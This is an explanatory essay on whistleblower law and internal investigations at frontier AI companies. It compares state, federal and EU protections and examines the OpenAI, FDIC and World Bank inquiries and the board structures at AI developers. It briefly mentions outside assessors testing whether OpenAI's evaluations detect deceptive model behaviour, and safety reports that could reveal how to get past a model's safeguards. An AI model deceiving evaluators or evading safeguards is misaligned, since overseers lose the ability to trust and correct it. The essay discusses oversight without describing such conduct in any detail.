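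Gandhi's argument would be stronger if SB 53 protected disclosures to the press. But the law protects only reports to public authorities and people inside the company, so including contractors would add fairly little risk to trade secrets. There would probably be more mistaken or malicious reports, and somebody would have to check them. But companies classify only about one internal report in ten as abusive, so the extra checking seems manageable when the alternative is to leave out people who test the models.

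### Other laws

| Law | Who it protects | Dangers that break no law | Anonymous internal channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Covered employees; all employees for violations | Catastrophic risks only | Required at large developers |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Much the same as California | Catastrophic risks only | Required at large developers |
| New York's general whistleblower law | Employees and contractors | Substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | No AI-specific rule |
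| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | Substantial and specific dangers to public health, public safety or national security | Not required |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, directors and others | Mostly limited to breaches of EU law | Confidential channel required; anonymity varies by country |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*, which began as SB 315, copies California's channel almost word for word, including the exception for an accused officer. But it leaves out the rule on proof that helps Californian employees in court, and it creates no right to sue under the new act. Its fines of up to $3 million don't apply to retaliation. Illinois employees can still rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act. METR (2026) explains that SB 315 also amends that act to protect good-faith disclosure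 of any violation of SB 315. The amendment doesn't specify who may receive the disclosure, so it may protect someone who goes to the press.

New York's original RAISE Act had a section protecting staff who reported safety concerns. An amended version signed in March 2026 removed it, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The removal has a limited effect because New York's general law already protects people who report a substantial danger to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. But the amended act does not require developers to give staff an anonymous channel for reporting concerns.

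Three Republican and three Democratic U.S. senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in 2025. The bill would cover any failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, with no minimum number of deaths. An employee could report to a regulator, a member of Congress, a supervisor or someone at the company with power to act. If she won a retaliation case, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. Her employer could not make her give up these rights by contract or force her into arbitration, a private process that replaces a court case.

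The bill is not close to passing on its own. Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* listed no action by June 2026 beyond the bill's referral to a committee in May 2025. In June 2026 its sponsors also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill (Sayidali and colleagues). By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defense bill, but the Senate version had cleared only the Armed Services Committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Broader talks on AI safety legislation had also stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported in late September that senators might not introduce a joint bill before the election.

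Congress could also weaken the existing protections. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. If the override covered SB 53's whistleblower section, staff in California would lose that section's protection for warning about dangers that break no law, unless Congress replaced it.

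The European Union's AI Act applies the EU Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the act. Since the act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, releasing such a model after a failed test could be a breach. METR says the directive gives enforceable protection to employees whose contracts are under EU law, which would exclude most engineers in San Francisco. The European AI Office, which enforces the act's rules on these models, has an online tool for reports from insiders. An American employee who uses it may reach someone competent to assess her report, but she can't count on European law to protect her job.

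### How a court decides a retaliation case

Suppose the engineer tells a director about the failed test in March. In May the company dismisses her for copying a confidential file, and she sues under SB 53. The case would turn on these questions:

1. **Did she make a protected report?** She must show that she was a covered employee, that she told a permitted recipient, and that she had reasonable cause to believe there was a qualifying danger or violation.
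2. **Did the company harm her?** Dismissal clearly counts. Exclusion from meetings is harder to prove and to value in money.
3. **Did her report contribute to the dismissal?** She has to show that this is more likely than not. Useful evidence includes the timing, what the decision-makers knew and how the company treated colleagues who copied similar files.
4. **Would the company have dismissed her anyway?** The company must now prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done so for legitimate, independent reasons.

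The final step helps her considerably. Suppose the evidence suggests a 65% chance that the company would have dismissed her for copying the file even if she had never reported anything. The company would win on this point under the ordinary civil standard, which requires a probability above 50%. But the final step requires clear and convincing evidence, which means a high probability, so 65% would probably not be enough.

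In many American employment cases, workers must show that the employer's stated reason for firing or disciplining them is a pretext. The California Supreme Court ruled in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022) that people who sue under the state's older whistleblower law don't have to do this. The federal bill would use a standard similar to California's.

SB 53 also allows the engineer to ask for a temporary court order before the case ends. The judge must consider whether her treatment would frighten other employees, and an appeal does not suspend the order. An order that gets her back to work could help her more than damages three years later. But a temporary order can't stop the company from disciplining her for conduct unrelated to her retaliation claim, and the company will argue that copying the file was unrelated.

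### Why a dismissal for mishandling information is hard to contest

Two companies could each dismiss an engineer for copying a file after she reported a failed test, one in retaliation and the other because it would have dismissed anyone who copied that file. Both could produce a real policy, an access log and a letter explaining the decision, so an outsider couldn't tell from these documents which company had retaliated. OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026 present the same difficulty.

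Records that only the company holds would help more. Retaliation looks more likely if security staff began searching the engineer's files the day after her report, and less likely if an automatic alert had already flagged the copying. A court can order the company to hand over such records, but the engineer may have to sue before she sees them.

Staff who challenge a leader often need documents to be believed. SB 53's whistleblower section protects "disclosing" information but doesn't state whether an employee may copy files to do so. An engineer would therefore be wise to ask a lawyer first, and to tell whoever receives the report where to find the original test results instead of taking them home.

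Reporting anonymously weakens a retaliation claim, much as telling only an ombuds does, because the person who reported would need evidence that someone at the company had identified or suspected them.

Because the company bears the burden of proof, an honest one could also lose if it would have dismissed the employee even without her report but kept poor records of how it treated earlier cases. The best protection for both sides is to write the rules on sensitive information before any dispute and apply them consistently. An independent director could also review the proposed dismissal of anyone who has recently reported a leader.

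### Does legal protection make people report?

The best evidence that reporting depends on how much workers stand to lose from retaliation comes from unemployment benefits, not from a whistleblower law. In *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing*, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found that when benefits rose in US states, workers filed more workplace safety complaints with the federal regulator. More generous benefits reduce what a worker loses if dismissed, which lowers L in the rule from the first section.

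This is good evidence that fear of losing income keeps some people silent. However, these were mostly ordinary complaints about workplace hazards, and workers took them outside the company. Unemployment benefits would also replace very little of the $2 million the engineer stands to lose, much of it in shares.

A retaliation law gives her only a chance of compensation. Suppose she has a 30% chance of winning a case and would recover 80% of her loss if she won. Her average recovery is then 24%, so L (her loss if punished) falls from $2 million to $1.52 million, before legal costs. The table shows how large the average recovery must be for her to report if B (the value of a fix to her) is still $1 million and r (the risk of punishment) is 30%.

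| Chance that her report fixes the problem | Highest loss at which she reports | Share of her loss the law must recover |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | About $333,000 | 83% |
| 40% | About $1.33 million | 33% |

Better laws and better internal channels reinforce each other. If a channel gave an employee a 40% chance of getting the problem fixed, a law that recovered a third of her loss on average would be enough for her to report it. Even a generous law would leave her silent if the channel were weak.

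The law could also reduce r by deterring retaliation. According to LawAI, California's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, or 0.002% of the revenue at which a developer counts as "large". A lawsuit that exposed internal documents would worry a chief executive much more than the fine would.

### Paying people who report

Some US programs pay whistleblowers a share of the money the government recovers. Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue on the federal government's behalf over fraud against it and keep part of the proceeds. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) used court decisions that changed the financial incentives for such suits to study the effects of those incentives. When incentives were stronger, people filed more suits, the government investigated for longer and joined a larger share of the suits, and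 a larger share ended in settlement.

The study is reasonable evidence that rewards don't mainly attract weak claims, because the government would probably have joined a smaller share of the cases if they did. But fraud against the government usually involves a sum that a court can recover, and an unsafe release may not.

The fines for AI developers are also too small to fund large rewards. SB 53 caps its main penalty at $1 million per violation. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock market, pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what it collects in successful cases above $1 million. If SB 53 paid rewards at the SEC's top rate, the engineer would receive at most $300,000 for one violation, and only if the state won, but she could lose more than six times that amount.

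### Where the 75% and 95% figures come from

Supporters of whistleblower rewards often say that about 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers first reported internally. The figure comes from the SEC's annual reports to Congress. The share was more than 75% in the report for fiscal year 2021 and slightly higher in some earlier reports.

The 75% figure covers only award recipients who were current or former employees of the company. It includes those who understood that a supervisor or the compliance staff already knew about the problem, so some of the 75% may never have reported it internally.

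It does show that the prospect of a large payment didn't stop most of these insiders from raising the problem at work or checking that someone there knew. It doesn't show how well internal channels work, because people whose companies fixed the problem had little reason to go to the SEC. These two invented companies would produce the same percentage:

| | Company X | Company Y |
|---|---|---|
| People who report internally | 1,000 | 100 |
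| Reports the company resolves | 925 | 25 |
| People who then go to the SEC | 75 | 75 |
| People who go straight to the SEC | 25 | 25 |
| Share of SEC reporters who first reported internally | 75% | 75% |

Company X resolves more than nine in ten internal reports, and Company Y resolves one in four.

A second figure is that 95% of documented retaliation was against people who had reported internally. Its origin is unclear, so it deserves much less weight than the SEC's figure. Even if it is correct, it doesn't show that reporting internally is riskier than reporting externally. Suppose 95 of 100 people report internally, five go to a regulator, and a fifth of each group suffers retaliation. Then 19 of the 20 victims, or 95%, reported internally, although both groups faced the same risk.

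Internal reporting probably still carries more risk than reporting to a regulator. An employer can't retaliate for a report it doesn't know about, and a regulator may keep the reporter's name secret for years. To compare the risks properly, a researcher would need to know how many people used each route and how many of them suffered retaliation.

### Does an outside route weaken internal channels?

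Companies often worry that staff who can easily go to a regulator will stop using the internal channel. The company would then lose the chance to fix problems early, and small misunderstandings could become official investigations.

An outside route can have the opposite effect. If the chief executive knows the engineer can take a failed test to a regulator, he has more reason to deal with her internal report properly. This raises p, the chance that her report leads to a fix, even if she never contacts the regulator. UK banks must tell staff that they may go to a regulator first. Stubben and Welch found no evidence that active internal systems in American companies led to more reports to regulators. Neither fact is direct evidence of what happens when an outside route opens. The SEC figure is also consistent with the two routes working together, partly because the SEC's rules reward people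 who use internal channels first.

The design of a law affects whether people report internally or externally. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the US Supreme Court ruled that the retaliation protections in the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, cover only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who wants those protections therefore has a reason to go to the SEC early. SB 53 avoids this problem by protecting covered employees whether they report to a manager or to the Attorney General.

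All of this depends on a regulator that a chief executive takes seriously. LawAI concludes that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, and that the state's emergency services office lacks clear powers to make a company change its behavior. In an AIWI survey that Ganz and Koch cite, every respondent from a frontier AI company had little or no confidence that the government would understand and act on their concerns. Ganz and Koch don't say how many people responded, and the respondents may not be typical.

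The Attorney General's office has said it is hiring an AI expert, which should help it recognize a serious report. For now, reporting outside the company puts the most pressure on a chief executive who has broken a published commitment or misled the public. If he openly released a model that had failed a test and broke no rule, the engineer can warn the Attorney General, but the state may have no power to stop him.

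## Who can investigate a chief executive?

A director who receives the engineer's report about the failed test still has to find out whether it is true. A chief executive who influences that inquiry can avoid the consequences of an accurate report, even if he never learns who wrote it.

### Seven decisions

The usual safeguard in an inquiry is recusal, which means removing an accused or conflicted person from handling a report. The table below lists the seven decisions in an inquiry, roughly in order, on the assumption that the chief executive has stepped aside and the people who normally do these jobs have taken over.

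| Decision | Who may make it | How it can still go his way |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the case | Head of compliance | She answers to him and can call the matter a business disagreement |
| Hiring the investigator | General counsel | The counsel picks a law firm that wants more work from the company |
| Defining the questions | General counsel and the law firm | They ask whether the release broke a policy, not whether the directors saw the failed test |
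| Controlling the documents | Legal and security teams | They choose which files to search and withhold some as confidential legal advice |
| Seeing the draft | Executives who check it for errors | One of them tells him who said what |
| Deciding the outcome | The board | He recruited some of the directors, and a harsh finding would show that they had missed the problem |
| Publishing the result | Communications staff | They leave out whatever would embarrass him |

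If each of the seven decisions in the inquiry has a 90% chance of being free of the chief executive's influence, and the decisions are independent, the chance that all seven are free of it is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. In practice, one general counsel loyal to the chief executive could affect several of the decisions, so replacing that person would help a lot.

The board could give all seven decisions to one or two directors who don't depend on the chief executive, with money to hire their own lawyers. The chief executive should still have a chance to answer the allegations before anyone decides that they are true. He can answer them without seeing the draft report or the witnesses' names, and investigators should copy the documents before they tell him anything.

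### The WilmerHale review of OpenAI

After Sam Altman's dismissal and return as OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023, the new board promised an independent review of what had happened.

Altman had helped to choose that board. GeekWire's *‘Strong, strong no’* describes text messages that came out at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. While negotiating his return, Altman proposed to Microsoft's executives a board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo. Although D'Angelo had voted to dismiss him, and Altman seems to have seen Summers as a concession he could live with, Altman had still proposed the people who would oversee the review of him.

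OpenAI announced in December 2023 that a committee of Taylor and Summers was in charge of the review and had chosen WilmerHale after interviewing several law firms. D'Angelo was a witness, so it made sense to leave him off the committee. Altman had told staff that he looked forward to "working closely with them" on steps that included overseeing the review. This may have been only politeness, but a recused executive would have had no part in those steps.

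The review itself was substantial. According to OpenAI, WilmerHale conducted dozens of interviews and read more than 30,000 documents. It looked at management and governance issues that people had raised with the old board, and at others it found along the way. On 8 March 2024 the committee published a summary with these main findings:

- a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman led to his dismissal;
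- the old board's public statement accurately described its reasons;
- the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances;
- the old board acted in haste, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond;
- it had the discretion to dismiss him, but his conduct "did not mandate removal".

The old board said it dismissed Altman because he had not been consistently candid. The summary confirms that this was the reason, but doesn't say whether the directors were right. The last finding, that his conduct did not require dismissal, leaves open whether it justified dismissal. An employee who read the summary therefore couldn't tell whether Altman had misled the board often, once or never.

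The committee recommended that the full board endorse the 21 November decision to rehire Altman. That decision was part of the deal that put Taylor and Summers on the board, so they would have found it awkward to conclude that rehiring him was a mistake. Altman rejoined the board on the day the summary came out.

Tech Brew, summarizing an investigation by *The New Yorker*, reports that the review never produced a written report. Companies sometimes ask for oral findings so that opponents can't obtain a report in a lawsuit. This precaution is understandable, but it means that nobody can compare the summary with a fuller account.

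### The dispute about the review

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had dismissed Altman and then left, did not accept that the review had settled the matter. In *The Economist* in May 2024, they wrote that senior leaders had privately told the old board of grave concerns, including that Altman cultivated a culture of lying. They complained that OpenAI had given few specifics to support its conclusion. Taylor and Summers replied that WilmerHale had examined these issues thoroughly, and that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact. Their experience is relevant to whether he should keep the job, but it is weak evidence of how he treated the previous board.

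Testimony in Musk's lawsuit later supplied some of the missing detail. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that former chief technology officer Mira Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. When asked, she said she did not think he was telling the truth. Toner described a pattern of secrecy and resistance to oversight in her testimony, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*.

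Murati's account doesn't strictly contradict the review, because WilmerHale described the directors' reasons for acting and she described Altman's conduct. But a false statement about a safety approval is the kind of conduct an engineer might report, and we can't tell from the summary whether Altman made one. Because the summary doesn't include witnesses' names, we also can't tell whether Murati told the reviewers the same thing.

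David Schizer, an expert witness for Musk's side, was asked to assume that Altman had released a model without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer said a board cannot accept such conduct (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). His opinion is useful as a standard for directors, but it isn't evidence that Altman did this.

An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The case was about OpenAI's shift towards making money, so the verdict doesn't establish who was right about Altman's honesty.

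The review's criticism of the old board has some merit. The directors could have avoided part of the problem by putting Altman on short paid leave, copying the relevant records and hearing his side before deciding. Leave would have made it harder for him to interfere, as Ilya Sutskever had feared he would, but staff might well have revolted anyway.

### The hotline at the FDIC

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits at American banks. In November 2023 the *Wall Street Journal* reported widespread sexual harassment and other misconduct there. The agency's board set up a special committee that did not include the chairman, Martin Gruenberg. One of the committee's leaders, Michael Hsu, sat on the FDIC board because he ran a different banking regulator, so he didn't depend on Gruenberg for his job.

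The committee hired the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, which opened its own hotline instead of relying on the agency's channels. More than 500 people came forward.

Very few had used the internal channels before. In a survey the FDIC's inspector general published in 2020, 191 of 2,376 respondents said they had experienced sexual harassment at the agency between January 2015 and April 2019. The FDIC recorded 12 such allegations in the same period. Even if all 12 came from those 191 respondents, only about 6% of them had reported it. The true share was probably lower, because many employees didn't answer the survey.

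The figures of 12 and 500 are not directly comparable because Cleary Gottlieb also heard about bullying and discrimination, spoke to former employees, and opened its hotline after national publicity. People who had stayed silent for years could see that others were complaining and that Congress was paying attention. The hotline's independence probably helped, but nobody can say how much of the difference it explains.

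In a report published in May 2024, Cleary Gottlieb said that Gruenberg's conduct was not a root cause of the harassment, but it described employees' accounts of his temper and questioned whether staff would trust him to change the culture. The special committee could publish this criticism but couldn't dismiss him. About two weeks after the report, when the Democratic chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had called for new leadership, Gruenberg said he would resign once the Senate confirmed a successor. The Senate never confirmed one, and he stayed until January 2025.

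### The World Bank's inquiry

The World Bank's annual *Doing Business* ranking compared how easy it was to run a business in different countries. After staff reported irregularities in the data, the bank hired WilmerHale, the same firm that later reviewed events at OpenAI. In September 2021 WilmerHale found that Kristalina Georgieva, formerly the bank's second most senior official, had pressured staff to improve China's position in the 2018 edition. China had moved from 85th to 78th after changes to the data.

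Georgieva denied this. She had left in 2019 to lead the International Monetary Fund (IMF), so the bank could no longer discipline her, but it also had less reason to protect her. The bank published the findings and ended the rankings.

The IMF's board then questioned both WilmerHale and Georgieva, the IMF's leader. In October 2021 it said that the information "did not conclusively demonstrate" that she had played an improper role, and it kept her in the job. Georgieva's lawyer had complained that WilmerHale treated her as a witness and didn't tell her she was a subject of the inquiry. The firm rejected this. If the complaint was right, the board had good reason to be cautious about the findings.

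The board's wording also mattered, because conclusive proof is a much higher standard than the ordinary civil one. OpenAI's board similarly set a high standard when it asked whether Altman's conduct "mandated" removal. Decision-makers can accept every fact in an inquiry and still clear the accused by setting a high enough standard, so they should choose the standard before they see the findings.

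| | OpenAI | FDIC | World Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who oversaw the inquiry | Two directors whom the accused had proposed | A committee that excluded the chairman | An organization that the accused had left |
| What it published | A short summary | The full report | The full report |
| Who decided the outcome | The new board | Gruenberg himself, under political pressure | The IMF's board |
| What happened to the leader | Kept his job and regained his board seat | Left about eight months after the report | Kept her job |

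Three cases are too few, and the allegations in them too different, to show that independent inquiries lead to tougher outcomes. But the two published reports let outsiders judge the decisions that followed. Employees at the FDIC could read what investigators concluded about their chairman, while OpenAI's staff had to rely on a few paragraphs from the company's board.

### What OpenAI's directors can do

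OpenAI has two boards. The board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the company and can replace its directors. The company's own board can dismiss the chief executive. The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures and stop a release. It is therefore best placed to help the engineer, because it could delay the model without first deciding whether Altman had done anything wrong.

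The two boards have nearly the same members. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site critical of the company, counts 11 directors at the Foundation, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. Altman is a member of both, and ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) notes that Taylor chairs both. If the company's board mishandled a complaint about Altman, the nine shared directors would be reviewing their own board's decision, and recusing them all would leave two people to decide.

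Both remaining directors know the subject well. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano is a leading AI safety researcher. OpenAI appointed Christiano in September 2026, about six weeks before its agreement with California's Attorney General required it to add a second director of this kind. The Foundation could ask these two to run any inquiry into the chief executive, which would be much simpler than finding a new committee during a crisis.

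Directors would still need information. Toner testified that OpenAI's old board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from social media, even though its members had the same legal authority over the company as any other directors. The safety committee now has a formal role in releases, so it would probably hear about a launch in advance. But unless it has its own staff with direct access to the test results, executives could still leave a failed test out of the papers they give it.

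Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, propose changing corporate law to require AI startups to have a board-level safety committee. This would stop a chief executive from persuading the board to abolish the committee, and would help most at developers that don't have one. OpenAI's experience suggests the law should also cover who belongs to the committee and what it can inspect.

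### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic said in 2023 that the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust would be able to elect and remove a growing share of the company's directors, eventually a majority. The trustees choose their own successors. The company's stock market listing in November 2026 may have changed some of these terms.

To dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, the trust would have to persuade the directors or replace some of those it elected. This takes time, which the engineer may not have if the release is two weeks away. The original arrangement also allowed a large enough majority of shareholders to change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement, so the trustees would have to keep the support of some shareholders.

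Recusal is unusually complicated at Anthropic because the company's president, Daniela Amodei, is the chief executive's sister and has also sat on the board. She might judge a complaint about him fairly, but the person who made it should not have to rely on that. A rule that recused only the accused person would still allow her to take part in handling the complaint.

The trustees also depend on the company for much of what they know. Anthropic plans for at least one outside expert with no stake in the result to review its Risk Reports once its models can automate AI research or greatly speed it up. That reviewer could notice a missing test. It would help if the trustees could talk to the reviewer without an executive present.

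### When the founder controls the votes

Fan and Nguyen explain that investors in an ordinary startup usually have seats on the board and can influence the hiring and firing of senior managers. These investors may not want to delay a profitable release, but they can remove a founder who misleads them.

Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta through shares that carry ten votes each. Meta's directors could hire a law firm to investigate him and vote to dismiss him, but he could then replace them. Investigators at such a company can uncover and publish facts, and directors can resign in protest. Only a court or regulator could impose an outcome he didn't accept.

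Voting control is less of a problem when the chief executive doesn't hold it. At Alphabet, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold about half the votes, and neither is chief executive. If they believed a report about the chief executive, they could make his removal much easier. Staff would have more difficulty pursuing a concern about one of the founders.

| Who could act | What they can learn without the executives | Whom they can remove |
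|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | What staff and outsiders tell its members directly | Nobody, as far as is publicly known, but it can stop a release |
| OpenAI Foundation's board | The same | The company's directors |
| Anthropic's trust | What staff, outside reviewers and its own directors tell it | The directors it elects |
| Independent directors under a controlling founder | What their own lawyers find | The chief executive, until the founder replaces them |

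### Outside evaluators as a second recipient

A company could send a copy of any report about its chief executive to someone outside the company. That person wouldn't have to investigate, but would know the report existed and could ask a few weeks later what the directors had done about it. The company could then no longer close the case without anyone noticing.

OpenAI already has outside assessors working in its offices. It announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that they would come from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to examine whether OpenAI's own tests detect behavior such as deception by its models. People who do this work could probably judge the engineer's failed test better than most directors.

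However, the current rules make them a risky choice for her. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that, under the terms Apollo Research described, if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts the assessors, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. The engineer's attempt to report in confidence would therefore alert the company. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages.

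OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the program because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise in September to give evaluators access like an employee's. After their dismissal in October, Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use their case to end its work with METR or give outside auditors much less access. METR still works with OpenAI, so the first fear was too pessimistic.

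OpenAI could keep its rule for ordinary contacts and make an exception for concerns about leaders. The assessors would then notify Kolter or Christiano instead of management. The assessors would also need some protection, because they may worry about losing access to the company's models if they pass on an accusation against the chief executive.

### Regulators, secrecy and security

A regulator doesn't need the chief executive's permission to stay involved, and it can have powers an evaluator lacks, such as demanding documents. A letter from legislators carries less force. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that 20 House Democrats asked Altman in October to protect whistleblowers, but he was free to decline.

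AI developers have a serious objection to sending reports to outside recipients. A report about a failed test might describe how to get past a model's safeguards, or reveal research that a competitor or foreign government would want to steal. A developer can't undo the theft of a model. The more people who receive such reports, the more likely it is that one of them will accidentally expose sensitive information.

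Most of this danger comes from the technical details, which the first message doesn't need. The engineer could give the date of the failed safety test, say where the company kept the results, and add that she doubted the directors knew. The outside recipient could then read the results on the company's premises. OpenAI's assessors already work in a secure environment on site, so the arrangement seems practical. Bank supervisors also routinely handle secret information, although they have had decades to develop rules for it and no AI regulator has.

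A second objection is that outsiders may misunderstand a report and cause a false alarm. This is a good reason to let the directors respond first, but not to let them decide alone whether anyone else ever finds out. Nolan (2026) observes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. A second recipient could keep the report secret and still prevent the company from having the only copy.
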